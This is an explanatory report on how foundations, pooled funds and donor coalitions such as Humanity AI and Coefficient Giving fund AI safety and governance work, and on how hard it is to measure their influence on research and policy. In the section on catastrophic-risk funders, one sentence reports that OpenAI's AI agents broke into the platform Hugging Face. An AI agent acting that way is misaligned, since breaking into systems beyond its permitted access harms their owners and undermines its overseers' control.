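# Philanthropic funders of AI safety and governance: how foundation coalitions and pooled funds shape research and policy priorities

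## What foundations, pooled funds and agenda setting are

Philanthropic funders of AI safety and governance are the foundations, donor advisers and wealthy families that pay for research, advocacy, journalism and training on the risks of artificial intelligence and on who should control it. Their budgets have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024. By September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In 2025, the MacArthur Foundation and nine other American funders launched Humanity AI, which they described as a five-year, $500 million initiative.

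Many of these funders now work together, and they hope to change which AI questions researchers study and policymakers take up. It is hard to tell whether they succeed, partly because so much of the money goes to people who were already working on those questions.

### Private foundations

US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Public charities include churches, hospitals, schools and groups that raise money from many sources. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, a private foundation typically has one major source of money, usually gifts from a single family or company, and mainly makes grants instead of running its own programmes. The donor's gift usually goes into an endowment, a stock of investments that pays for grants year after year. The Ford Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, has an endowment of $16 billion.

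Some large funders do not fit the definition. Coefficient Giving is an adviser whose staff investigate and recommend grants, and its *Our Structure* lists several separate bodies that award them. One is the Good Ventures Foundation, a private foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz co-founded in 2011, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. Moskovitz made a fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving's board of managers and Moskovitz sits on it, so the donors stay close to the decisions despite the more complicated legal form.

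A private foundation answers partly to the tax authorities. It must distribute about 5 percent of its assets each year and pay a 1.39 percent tax on its investment income, according to the Johnson Center, a research centre on philanthropy. A foundation that distributes too little owes a 30 percent tax on the shortfall, and another 100 percent if it does not make up the difference within 90 days of a notice, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. State attorneys general also protect charitable endowments, according to their national association, NAAG. These rules and oversight concern how foundations handle their money, while trustees choose which causes to fund, within a very wide idea of charity.

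In a 2013 Boston Review essay, the political theorist Rob Reich raised concerns about how little foundations are held accountable. Citizens cannot vote a foundation out, and it has no customers who could take their business elsewhere. Grantees are reluctant to complain because they want the next grant, and the board may consist entirely of the donor and the donor's relatives. The public also bears part of the cost, because gifts to foundations reduce the donor's taxes. Reich still defends foundations because they can fund things a majority would never vote for and run long, risky experiments that companies and elected officials avoid.

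A foundation insider replied in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* that this picture of accountability is too formal. Foundations worry about their reputations and about Congress, and a rich person who spends money directly faces fewer disclosure rules and fewer limits on lobbying. The worry about Congress has grounds. Beaty (2025), in *How bipartisan support helped foundations avoid a 600% tax increase*, reported that two Republican senators and a coalition of funders and nonprofits had stopped a steep rise in the tax on the largest endowments. In July 2026 a House committee advanced four bills with new reporting duties and limits for some tax-exempt organisations, according to PwC's *Ways and Means Committee advances tax-exempt organization transparency and foreign influence bills* (2026). But these threats are aimed at foundations as a class, so it is hard to see how they would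 correct a foundation that had picked the wrong question about AI.

### Three ways of funding together

A coalition is a group of funders that announces shared goals, whether or not its members share money. Coalitions vary widely in how much their members share, and *Types of Funder Collaboratives*, from Candid, a nonprofit that studies foundations, gives a usable scale.

The loosest arrangement is informal coordination, in which funders meet to share news about a field and discuss strategy, but each makes its own decisions. Candid calls such a group a learning network. Some of these networks later coordinate more closely.

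In aligned grantmaking, funders agree on goals, and each makes grants from its own budget that count towards them. Candid's example is a partnership of seven foundations that supported African universities. Each foundation reviewed proposals by its own procedure and paid its grants separately, but the grants to a given grantee added up to a total the foundations had agreed beforehand. A member of another such group, quoted in Candid's *Types of Advocacy Collaboratives*, recalled that meetings ended with a tally of the grants everyone was considering, which showed what still needed money.

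A pooled fund holds money from several funders in one account and grants it through one decision process, so nobody can trace a particular grant to a particular donor. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Shifting Power* includes handing over grantmaking authority in its definition. How much authority each funder keeps depends on the fund's rules. Some funds give every funder one vote, and others weight votes by contribution. One grantmaker told Candid that aligned funding is easier because it needs less agreement and fewer staff. Another described colleagues in a pooled fund who lost track of whether they were speaking for themselves, their foundation or the fund.

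Other guides use nearly the same categories. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Funder Collaboratives* (2021) adds the case in which a lead funder makes the decisions for everyone. Bridgespan's *There are a range of ways to collaborate* uses a scale, at the far end of which a funder gives its money to a more expert funder to re-grant.

Humanity AI combines two of these arrangements. Its members make aligned grants, including $10 million announced by the MacArthur Foundation, and also pay into a pooled fund at Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, the coalition's fiscal sponsor (the established charity that legally holds its money). The difference matters for any claim about influence, because a pooled fund has its own list of grants, which can be examined for what it chose and why, while a total for aligned grants may include a good deal that the members would have given anyway. The headline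 figure does not show additionality, which is the share of an announced sum or result that would not have existed without the coalition.

### Two families of AI funders

Public-interest coalitions such as Humanity AI fear that a handful of companies will decide how AI affects work, democracy, schools and culture. To give other people a say, they fund policy research, advocacy, journalism and community projects. Catastrophic-risk funders such as Coefficient Giving fear that misuse of advanced AI, or loss of control over it, could endanger civilisation, so they fund technical safety research, governance work and the growth of both fields, as Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* sets out.

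The two families partly overlap. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). EA Funds runs a fund mainly for reducing catastrophic risk, but is open to other work on making the arrival of advanced AI go well. The co-founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for warnings about extinction, and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people's control over their own data. Some grantees could fit either family. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations has a Humanity AI grant to analyse major AI issues facing the United States and the world, which could include catastrophic risk.

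Other funders belong to neither, usually because they care more about spreading AI's benefits than about restraining the technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) found that donors with technology fortunes tended to focus on the benefits and older foundations on the dangers, with Moskovitz and Elon Musk among the exceptions. The Gates Foundation has since pledged $1 billion over two years for uses of AI in health, schooling and farming and for models trained on local languages (Pollard, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits to explore what AI could do for them, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

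Far larger sums may follow. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The fund would hold $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. One percent of the fund would be twice Humanity AI's five-year budget, and the money would come from a company whose products the other funders want scrutinised.

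### Agenda setting

Agenda setting is influence over which questions get attention, rather than over the answers. A foundation that funds ten studies of AI and wages helps put wages on the agenda, even if all ten find no effect and its staff never see a draft. The usual safeguards of academic independence, such as a rule that funders may not edit a report, do not limit this influence.

Concern about the power of philanthropy predates the AI funders. *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies* (Bernholz, Cordelli and Reich) treats philanthropy as a form of power, and cites a policy analyst's complaint that the tastes of very rich individuals were displacing national priorities and peer review in science. Funders of AI work are often open about wanting such power, at least on behalf of others. The Siegel Family Endowment, a member of Humanity AI, wrote that the coalition means to challenge the story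 that technology executives tell about AI and "shift who gets to write it." A common argument for using philanthropic power this way is that the agenda is already far from neutral. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the industry, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that AI companies were so dominant that they were shaping the research field.

Funders can shape an agenda through selection or redirection. Selection means funding people who already hold a view or work on a question, so that their work grows. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a group that tracks the progress of AI and is roughly tripling its capacity. Redirection means funding that leads people to work on something they would not otherwise have chosen. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman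 set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to take up AI safety. Humanity AI (2026) hopes for a similar effect from its $10 million open call, a public grant competition that invites applicants who have not usually seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI.

The distinction between selection and redirection is less clear once an organisation starts hiring. A grant may select an institute and also redirect an economist who leaves a bank to join it. The distinction still matters because selection can make a position look more popular without changing anyone's mind. Redirection changes what people do, though some may return to their earlier work when the grants stop.

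Funders can also build new organisations, as Coefficient Giving did with $160 million for Resolution, a group led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They can train people and help place them in influential jobs. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covers training and mentorship programmes. Funders can also support work that draws public attention to AI. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center to help journalists around the world report on AI.

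### The counterfactual problem

Saying that a grant caused an outcome means that the outcome would not have happened without it. Any funder's influence is hard to judge, mainly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant (the counterfactual).

In a hypothetical case, a pooled fund gives a policy institute $500,000 in March. In November the institute publishes a report on AI and jobs, several newspapers cover it, and the fund lists the report among its achievements. Whether the fund deserves credit depends partly on the institute's plans from the previous winter. If they already included the report, the grant did not supply the idea. The grant may still have made the report possible, depending on whether the institute had reserves or another willing donor. If the director honestly estimates a 60 percent chance that the institute would have found the money elsewhere,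 then over many such grants the fund could take credit for about two reports in every five.

Even that may credit the grant with the wrong result. If the institute would have paid for the jobs report from its own reserves, the grant's real effect was to free those reserves for something else, perhaps a project on privacy that does not appear in the fund's annual review.

If three other institutes published similar reports that autumn because layoffs were in the news, newspaper readers would have met the same argument without the grant. If one member of the pooled fund would have given the institute the same $500,000 by itself, the grant may have mattered, but the coalition added nothing. The grant's effects also include whatever work the institute's researchers put aside to write about jobs.

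Some funders try to estimate part of this in advance. Longview, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, tells contributors to its pooled fund that they need not investigate each organisation's "counterfactual likelihood of funding" themselves. Afterwards, the most useful comparison would be between grantees and institutes that applied and narrowly missed out. Comparing grantees with all other organisations is misleading because funders choose organisations that are doing well, and the better they choose, the less their grantees' later success shows what the grants achieved. Humanity AI, for example, described its first grantees as already able to shape the conversation on AI, so if they are prominent in 2027, some of that prominence will predate the grants.

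### Which evidence can answer which question

Grant records are the firmest evidence but also the narrowest, since they show only who paid whom, how much, and for what stated purpose. Self-reports by grantees, funders and the evaluators they hire are the easiest source on what happened after a grant was made. A grantee knows better than anyone whether a project would have gone ahead without the grant, but has good reason to tell the funder that the money was decisive.

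Studies of research communities can test whether topics, careers and citations shifted as funding grew, but something else, such as a striking new AI model, may have drawn both money and researchers to a topic. Case studies of policy and journalism trace the path from a grant to a bill or a news story. They are the best way to learn how successful grants have influence, but a poor guide to how often grants succeed, because researchers seldom write up the ones that led nowhere.

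Statistical and historical studies of philanthropy outside AI come closest to answering the counterfactual question, because some of them can compare funded work with similar unfunded work. But results from older, steadier fields may not apply to AI safety and governance, where a single funder's yearly commitments grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

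## How funder coalitions on AI formed, from 2017 to 2026

Donors paid for work on AI's risks before they formed coalitions. In 2015 Open Philanthropy began funding research on the dangers and promise of AI, with grants running to tens of millions of dollars, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). That December, Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit. In January 2017 Hoffman joined a different group of donors, who were more concerned with software that was already selecting people's news and affecting which loans they could get.

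### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, 2017

Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each gave $10 million to the new Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. Johnson (2017), in *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics*, reported all five contributions, which total $27 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's later figure of $26 million seems to leave out Pallotta's contribution.

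The donors hoped that social scientists, philosophers, faith leaders, economists and lawyers would help shape AI research alongside engineers and companies. Hoffman added that AI could influence schooling, health care and criminal justice while the data and code behind its decisions stayed largely invisible. Four months earlier, Facebook, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google had formed the Partnership on AI. The new fund paid universities to study some of the same questions, though one of its two largest donors had just helped to start an AI laboratory.

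Two existing centres, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, became the fund's anchor institutions, with representatives on its governing board. Harvard Law School described the mission as research that advances AI for the public interest, with an emphasis on applied work and education. It also said that people across the university were already working on AI, so some of the $27 million probably went to expanding work the two centres already did. The total is still easy to interpret, because every donor's contribution was public and went into one fund.

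### The European AI & Society Fund, 2020

Seven foundations launched the European AI Fund in September 2020, while the European Commission was preparing what became the EU's AI Act. They wanted to influence the direction of AI in Europe by strengthening civil society groups working on policy and technology, and offered to help smaller organisations build capacity, as Research Professional News reported.

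The fund, since renamed the European AI & Society Fund, has more than doubled its membership. It reported in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* that it had raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months. The partners include Hewlett, a donor to the 2017 fund, and the AI Collaborative, an initiative of The Omidyar Group. The Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij has also joined, with €1 million for a new five-year strategy.

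Since 2020, the fund has worked with 20 funders and awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries. That is roughly €2.5 million a year, which is small for a fund that hopes to influence policy across a continent. The grant total should not be added to the earlier figure, which counts recent money coming into the fund.

The partners believe that Europe offers the best opportunity to back policies that protect people's rights. Many also joined to learn what AI means for their broader work on social justice, democracy or human rights. Eli Sugarman of Hewlett said that taking part had helped the foundation "situate Europe within our emerging AI grantmaking".

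That remark suggests one way a pooled fund can bring in extra money. A Californian foundation with few contacts in Europe would find it expensive to vet a four-person digital rights group in Slovenia, for example, and might not do it. Through the fund, it can support such groups without vetting each one. However, Sugarman was speaking in the fund's own publicity and did not say what Hewlett would have done without the fund.

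### The White House and the ten foundations, 2023

On 1 November 2023, ten American funders announced that they would align their grants on AI. They were the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla, Heising-Simons and Open Society foundations, along with Omidyar Network, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund. According to Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023), they were contributing more than $200 million in total. They argued that AI was already doing significant harm, often to marginalised communities, and that its rapid spread required coordinated action by government, companies, charities and the public.

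The five priorities came, at least formally, from the White House. Kamala Harris, then the US Vice President, named five areas of need that same day, and the foundations adopted them:

- protecting democracy, rights and freedoms
- using AI in the public interest to improve people's lives
- helping workers to thrive as AI changes their industries
- making AI models and companies more transparent and accountable
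- developing international rules and norms

MacArthur Foundation described the initiative as aligning the ten funders' grants with "Vice President Kamala Harris's framework".

It is less clear who had influenced whom. On the day Harris named the five areas, the foundations had already sorted their ongoing work under the same five headings and described it as building on years of investment. They had almost certainly seen the list in advance and may have helped to write it. Harris, then vice president, could point to $200 million that Congress did not have to approve, and the foundations got her public endorsement.

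This makes the 2023 priorities a poor test of whether foundations influence policy. The Vice President had publicly raised the subject of AI and workers' rights before the coalition had done anything together. If a federal agency had issued rules on it in 2024, the foundations could have listed them as a success even though the agency might have been following the White House.

### Humanity AI, 2025

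Ten foundations announced Humanity AI on 14 October 2025, without a government partner. By early 2025 the Trump administration was rolling back the first federal rules on AI, and the coalition presented itself mainly as a counterweight to the technology companies. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) names Omidyar Network and MacArthur as co-chairs and says the coalition aims to give people beyond Silicon Valley a stake in AI's future.

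The members act together partly because they have little money by the industry's standards. Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* put the $500 million at a quarter of the first funding round of one start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, told the magazine that even his foundation's entire $9 billion would not come close to what companies and investors were spending. He hoped that ten foundations with slightly different angles could share knowledge and achieve more together. Michele Jawando, Omidyar Network's president, wanted to "pull up a few more chairs at the table". She thought this would benefit companies too, because people who feel shut out of an industrial revolution tend to turn against it.

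Six of the 2023 funders are also founding members of Humanity AI: Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla and Omidyar Network. The other four, Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society and Wallace, are not. The Doris Duke, Mellon and Lumina foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment are founding members that were not among the 2023 funders. The launch announcement gave no reason for the four absences, and a foundation can still fund AI work outside a coalition. Omidyar Network is the only funder that took part in 2017, 2023 and 2025.

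The new funders help explain why the priorities changed. Mellon and Doris Duke support the arts and humanities, and Lumina supports education after high school. Humanity AI has headings for humanities and culture and for education, neither of which was a separate priority in 2023. International rules were a priority in 2023 but came off the list when Open Society, a human rights funder active in many countries, dropped out. Humanity AI says it supports US-based efforts.

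The headings may mostly describe what the members already fund. If so, Mellon may be giving much the same grants to much the same humanities departments, some of which have begun to write about AI. Alternatively, the coalition may have persuaded arts and education funders to move money into a subject they had ignored. The membership list cannot settle this, but comparing Mellon's grants from before and after October 2025 could help.

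### What democracy, labour and security cover

Humanity AI's five headings are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and economy, and security. Members must make grants under at least one of them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). A foundation can therefore belong to the coalition without funding work on democracy, for instance.

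Democracy was on both the 2023 and 2025 lists. In 2023 it covered elections, disinformation, rules for AI that respect people's rights, and harm to groups that had historically faced discrimination. In 2025 the MacArthur Foundation again wrote of protecting rights and freedoms, while Omidyar Network listed access to trustworthy information, free expression and civic participation. Omidyar Network also included transparency and accountability in the use of AI, which had been part of a separate priority in 2023.

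The goals for labour changed more. The 2023 funders wanted to give workers power through labour rights and a say in how employers use AI. They also promised new economic thinking on competition, trade and industrial policy. The stated goal under the 2025 heading is to make sure that AI enhances how people work instead of replacing them. These goals can conflict. For example, a union might use its say over AI to negotiate generous redundancy terms, which would give workers power without preventing their replacement.

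Security is the vaguest heading. In 2023 the funders mentioned national and international security among the things AI threatened, but did not make it a priority. In 2025 it became one, and the members explained it in different ways:

- MacArthur Foundation gave driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending as its examples, and Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) has the same wording.
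- Omidyar Network wrote of risks in critical sectors such as climate and energy.
- When MacArthur Foundation announced its own aligned grants, they included $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on national security.

A driverless car crash is a product safety issue, while an unfair loan refusal usually falls under consumer protection or discrimination law. The launch text links them through a demand to hold the people who build and deploy AI "to the highest standards". This is close to the accountability priority of 2023, which covered racial, social and economic bias and the power of large technology firms. The 2025 launch text does not mention racial bias or marginalised communities, both prominent in 2023. Security may have seemed an easier word to defend under a Republican administration, though this is a guess.

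Because the heading is broad, a total of the grants under it can mix very different kinds of work. Coefficient Giving also funds AI security, but as part of its work on catastrophic risk. Adding its security grants to Humanity AI's could put defences against dangerous AI systems in the same total as a study of mortgage decisions.

### How much of the money was new

Little of the money the 2023 coalition announced seems to have been new. MacArthur wrote at the time that the ten foundations were "already investing more than $200 million" in the coalition's five priorities. Omidyar Network wrote that they were "collectively contributing" the money and described the listed actions as ongoing work. But a week later, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed the sum among notable new grant awards and described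 the ten foundations as having "seeded the program".

The foundations promised to align their grants, coordinate new actions and meet again the following year. Nothing in their statements suggests that they pooled their money, and they did not say how many years the $200 million covered. That figure mostly reflects what the foundations were doing before the coalition existed, though the coalition may have changed how they spent some of the money or led to extra grants later.

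Humanity AI made a stronger claim, with MacArthur describing the $500 million as "new investments" over five years. But new investments don't necessarily add to what the foundations would have given anyway. When a foundation renews a three-year grant to a think tank, the renewal is a new grant, even if the think tank had been counting on it.

Whether Humanity AI represents an increase in spending depends on how many years the 2023 coalition's $200 million covered. Humanity AI's total comes to $100 million a year from ten foundations. If the $200 million covered two years of grants, the earlier coalition's ten members were already spending $100 million a year, and Humanity AI would be continuing at the same rate with some different members. If it covered five years, they were spending $40 million a year, and Humanity AI's rate would be roughly two and a half times as high. The public statements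 are consistent with either period.

Humanity AI has not published how its $500 million is split between aligned grants and the pooled fund. Its members planned to coordinate separate grants from autumn 2025 and to begin granting from the pool in 2026. In May 2026 the coalition announced more than $18 million in pooled grants, including $10 million for its open call, according to a release published by the Mellon and Ford foundations. The pooled grants announced so far are a little under 4 percent of the $500 million, although Ford's Lori McGlinchey called this a generational moment for philanthropy "to pool resources".

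The Packard Foundation's *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors* page lists a grant of $2.3 million over 60 months to the pool's administrator for Humanity AI. If all ten founding members gave the same amount, the administrator would receive $23 million, barely enough to cover the grants already announced and a small staff for five years. Other members have therefore probably given more than Packard, or will need to add money later. Packard's contribution does not reflect a general reluctance to pool money, since in the same year it gave $5 million over two years through the same administrator to a collaborative on gender and reproductive equity.

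An equal share of the $500 million would be $50 million per member. Packard's payment is less than 5 percent of that, and MacArthur's first $10 million of aligned grants is 20 percent, or about a year's worth. Unless the pool grows many times over, most of the $500 million will have to come from grants that each foundation chooses and funds on its own. It is also hardest to check whether these grants add to what the foundations would have given anyway. MacArthur says several of its aligned grants will help organisations to "scale" or "deepen" work they already do. Those organisations may well do more as a result, but MacArthur might have supported the expansion without a coalition.

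A coalition can add something even when it adds no money, so it goes too far to call the headline sums mostly publicity. If Ford was about to fund a third study of AI in hiring and learned from MacArthur that two were under way, it could instead fund work on something nobody was studying. An announcement can also attract other donors. Neither benefit depends on whether the total is $50 million or $500 million, so the headline sum doesn't measure them.

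### The funders concerned with catastrophic risk

The catastrophic-risk funders developed differently, mostly because one couple had enough money to build a large funder without partners. When Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started giving, they found little help for donors with a lot of money and no fixed idea of where it should go. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create a separate project instead of hiring staff for their own foundation. That project became Open Philanthropy, and they always intended other donors to use its research too.

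AI was only one of the project's causes, and some of its staff found it an odd one. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, had joined more than a decade earlier to research global public health and was a bit sceptical of its interest in AI, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The project expects to commit about ten times as much to AI in 2026 as Humanity AI's ten members plan to spend in an average year.

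On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. The new name accompanied a plan to help more donors find and fund good opportunities (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and it began offering free advice to anyone who wanted to donate a significant amount. Outside donors had given more than $300 million on its recommendation over the previous two years, mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The two major pooled funds it had launched by then were also for other causes, with $125 million to reduce lead exposure and $120 million for economic growth and abundance. By late 2025 Coefficient had shown that it could bring donors together, but it had not done so on this scale for AI.

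Several smaller funders let other donors support this work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, collects money from many individuals and makes mostly small grants to researchers and young projects. Longview runs pooled funds for the donors it advises. EA Funds has also started the Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects, and expects most of its grants to produce little and a few to succeed enough to make up for the rest. It believes that creating projects now will give later, richer donors projects worth expanding.

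These funders often work together through joint calls for proposals, which require much less commitment than a coalition. Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund invited proposals for work on whether AI systems could be conscious and what would follow if they were. They were willing to fund both new and existing organisations. Macroscopic, a nonprofit concerned with conflict, malicious use of AI and AI welfare, gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum. It also issued a joint call with another funder, Astralis, in 2026.

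A further joint call in 2026 shows how loosely funders can cooperate. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* invited applications for up to $1 million for research on safety when many AI systems interact. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, ran the process and limited overhead costs only on projects it funded itself. This suggests that applicants filled in one form while the funders kept separate budgets rather than pooling their money. A shared form saves researchers time and lets funders see the same proposals.

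A call like this has no large headline total to inflate, but additionality is still a problem for these funders because so many of them consider the same small group of organisations. Suppose a donor gives $1 million through Longview to a safety group that Coefficient would otherwise have funded. The group has no more money than it would have had anyway, and Coefficient has $1 million more for its next choice. The donor has in effect funded that next choice, which may be a good result, even though the gift is recorded as support for the safety group.

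Many of these funders also have a financial interest in the companies they worry about. Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds. The overlap extends beyond funders focused on catastrophic risk. Omidyar Network took a stake in Anthropic in 2024, with the stated goal of maintaining the company's ethical commitments.

Future giving may depend even more on AI companies. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, equal to four or five Gates Foundations, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that if more of the money for such investigations comes from AI shares,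 independent scrutiny of AI companies will be best funded when investors are most enthusiastic about them, and could shrink after a crash.

### Newer coalitions in autumn 2026

Humanity AI said at its launch that it would grow, but when it opened its call for proposals eleven months later, it still listed only its ten founding partners. Other groups formed alongside it.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition launched on 15 September 2026. Its members come from technology, policy, research, investment and philanthropy, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). It plans to coordinate policy work, design safer and more open AI systems, work with countries other than the United States and China, and run public campaigns. The coalition is closer to a campaign alliance than to a group of grantmakers and, unlike Humanity AI, has no headline funding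 total.

Six days later the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners to make AI work in languages that today's models handle badly. The partners include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, so this coalition works with the companies that Humanity AI wants to counterbalance. It hopes to reach more than 3 billion people over five years. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reported that members meant to do this by coordinating existing efforts better, which is unusually frank about how much new work the coalition would add. Google, for example, was already paying for a project to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district in India. A secretariat will track each partner's commitments, although the coalition had not settled its governance at launch.

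The largest new source of money is Anthropic's public benefit fund, not a coalition. Anthropic announced the fund in October 2026, and AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) valued it at around $70 billion. Olson reported that the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion. Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company, so the yearly payout rule for private foundations will not apply to it. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and intends to keep paying for most of its safety research from inside the company. It named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund. If it spends heavily there, it will soon fund far more work on AI and labour than the coalition that set out to give other people a say.

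## How a pooled fund is run

In May 2025 the Ford Foundation approved a $450,000 grant for the European AI & Society Fund. The grant went to the Network of European Foundations, which hosts the fund and receives money on its behalf. It is core support until May 2028, so it can cover the fund's salaries and meetings as well as its grants. Ford's public record doesn't show where the money goes after it reaches the Network. Some may reach a group such as Homo Digitalis, which has used the fund's support to challenge AI surveillance in Greece. If so, the group will deal with the fund's staff rather than with Ford.

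### From a foundation's board to a grantee

A contribution to a pooled fund starts as an ordinary grant. A foundation's board, or staff it has authorised, approves a sum, and the foundation signs an agreement with the fund's fiscal sponsor. The agreement covers the purpose, payment dates and reports, and often what happens to leftover money if the fund closes. The wording of the purpose affects how much control the foundation keeps over the use of its money. It can support the fund's work in general and leave later choices to the pool, or restrict its contribution to a particular area, such as grants on AI in schools.

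When a US private foundation pays a sponsor it does not control, it can normally count the payment towards its required yearly payout immediately. The sponsor may then hold the money for a year or two before granting it. A foundation's reported giving on AI can therefore rise well before any researcher or organiser has more to spend.

Humanity AI calls itself a sponsored project of Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which usually means that it is not a separate company or charity. The sponsor owns the money once it arrives, holds the account, employs the staff and signs the grants. An employee suing over a dismissal would sue Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, and a grantee that misspent its grant would have to answer to it. The ten foundations can recommend grants, but the sponsor's board has the legal authority to make the final decision.

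The sponsor needs that power for tax reasons too. A charity that simply passes money to whomever its donors name is a conduit, and the tax authorities can treat the donors as having made the grants themselves. For private foundations the test is earmarking, which means the sponsor's grant counts as the foundation's own if the foundation names the recipient or has an agreement, even an oral one, that lets it make the sponsor choose that recipient.

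This would change little if the recipient were a US public charity, since the foundation could have paid it directly. If the recipient were a company or a foreign association, the foundation would usually have to exercise "expenditure responsibility" under US law, which means investigating the recipient beforehand, restricting the use of the money in a written contract and reporting on the grant to the IRS. Funders' committees therefore tend to recommend grants and leave the formal approval to the sponsor. Sponsors probably refuse few of these recommendations, since a sponsor that often overruled its clients would soon lose some of them.

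The Network of European Foundations has the equivalent role in Europe, under Belgian law. An American funder such as Ford faces the extra checks just described when it makes a grant to a Belgian association, unless it can show that the association is equivalent to a US public charity. If Ford gives through the Network, it faces these checks only once.

Sponsors in the United States commonly charge between 5 and 15 percent of the money they handle for these services. At 8 percent, the Packard Foundation's $2.3 million contribution to Humanity AI would yield $184,000 in fees over five years. In return, the coalition gets the use of existing lawyers, accountants and payroll. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors sponsors more than 100 projects, according to its *Meet Our Team*, so Humanity AI shares those costs with many others.

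Some grants incur two fees. An individual artist can apply to Humanity AI only through a charity, which will usually charge for its help. If that charity and the fund's own sponsor each charged 8 percent, $100,000 from a foundation would leave the artist with $84,640, before deducting the fund's staff costs.

Those staff do most of the daily work. The European AI & Society Fund had a team of five, with help from other Network employees and occasional outside advisers, before it added a second co-director. It also recruited a grants officer jointly with Civitates, a separate European fund for democracy. Beth Goldberg became Humanity AI's first executive director on 29 July 2026, two months after it announced its first grants, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). She had spent eight years leading research and development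 at Jigsaw, a technology incubator inside Google. She and the funders oversee the coalition's strategy and its whole $500 million commitment, although each foundation still decides on its own aligned grants.

After the fund chooses a grantee, the sponsor sends a contract that sets the amount, grant period and reporting deadlines, and prohibits uses such as election campaigning. The contract also specifies whether the money is for one project or is general operating support, which the grantee may spend on any part of its charitable work.

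Reports then go back along the same route. A grantee might send the fund's staff ten pages, the staff might send the funders one page on each grantee, and a foundation's programme officer might give the board a single paragraph. Someone decides what to leave out at each stage, and a project that quietly failed is easy to omit. Unless someone asks for the original reports, the board that approved the money may know less about what it funded than if it had made the grant directly.

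### Paying for policy work without earmarking it for lobbying

A private foundation that spends money on lobbying, or earmarks a grant for it, owes a 20 percent tax on the amount, and another 100 percent if it does not correct the mistake in time. Public charities may lobby as long as it stays a limited part of their work.

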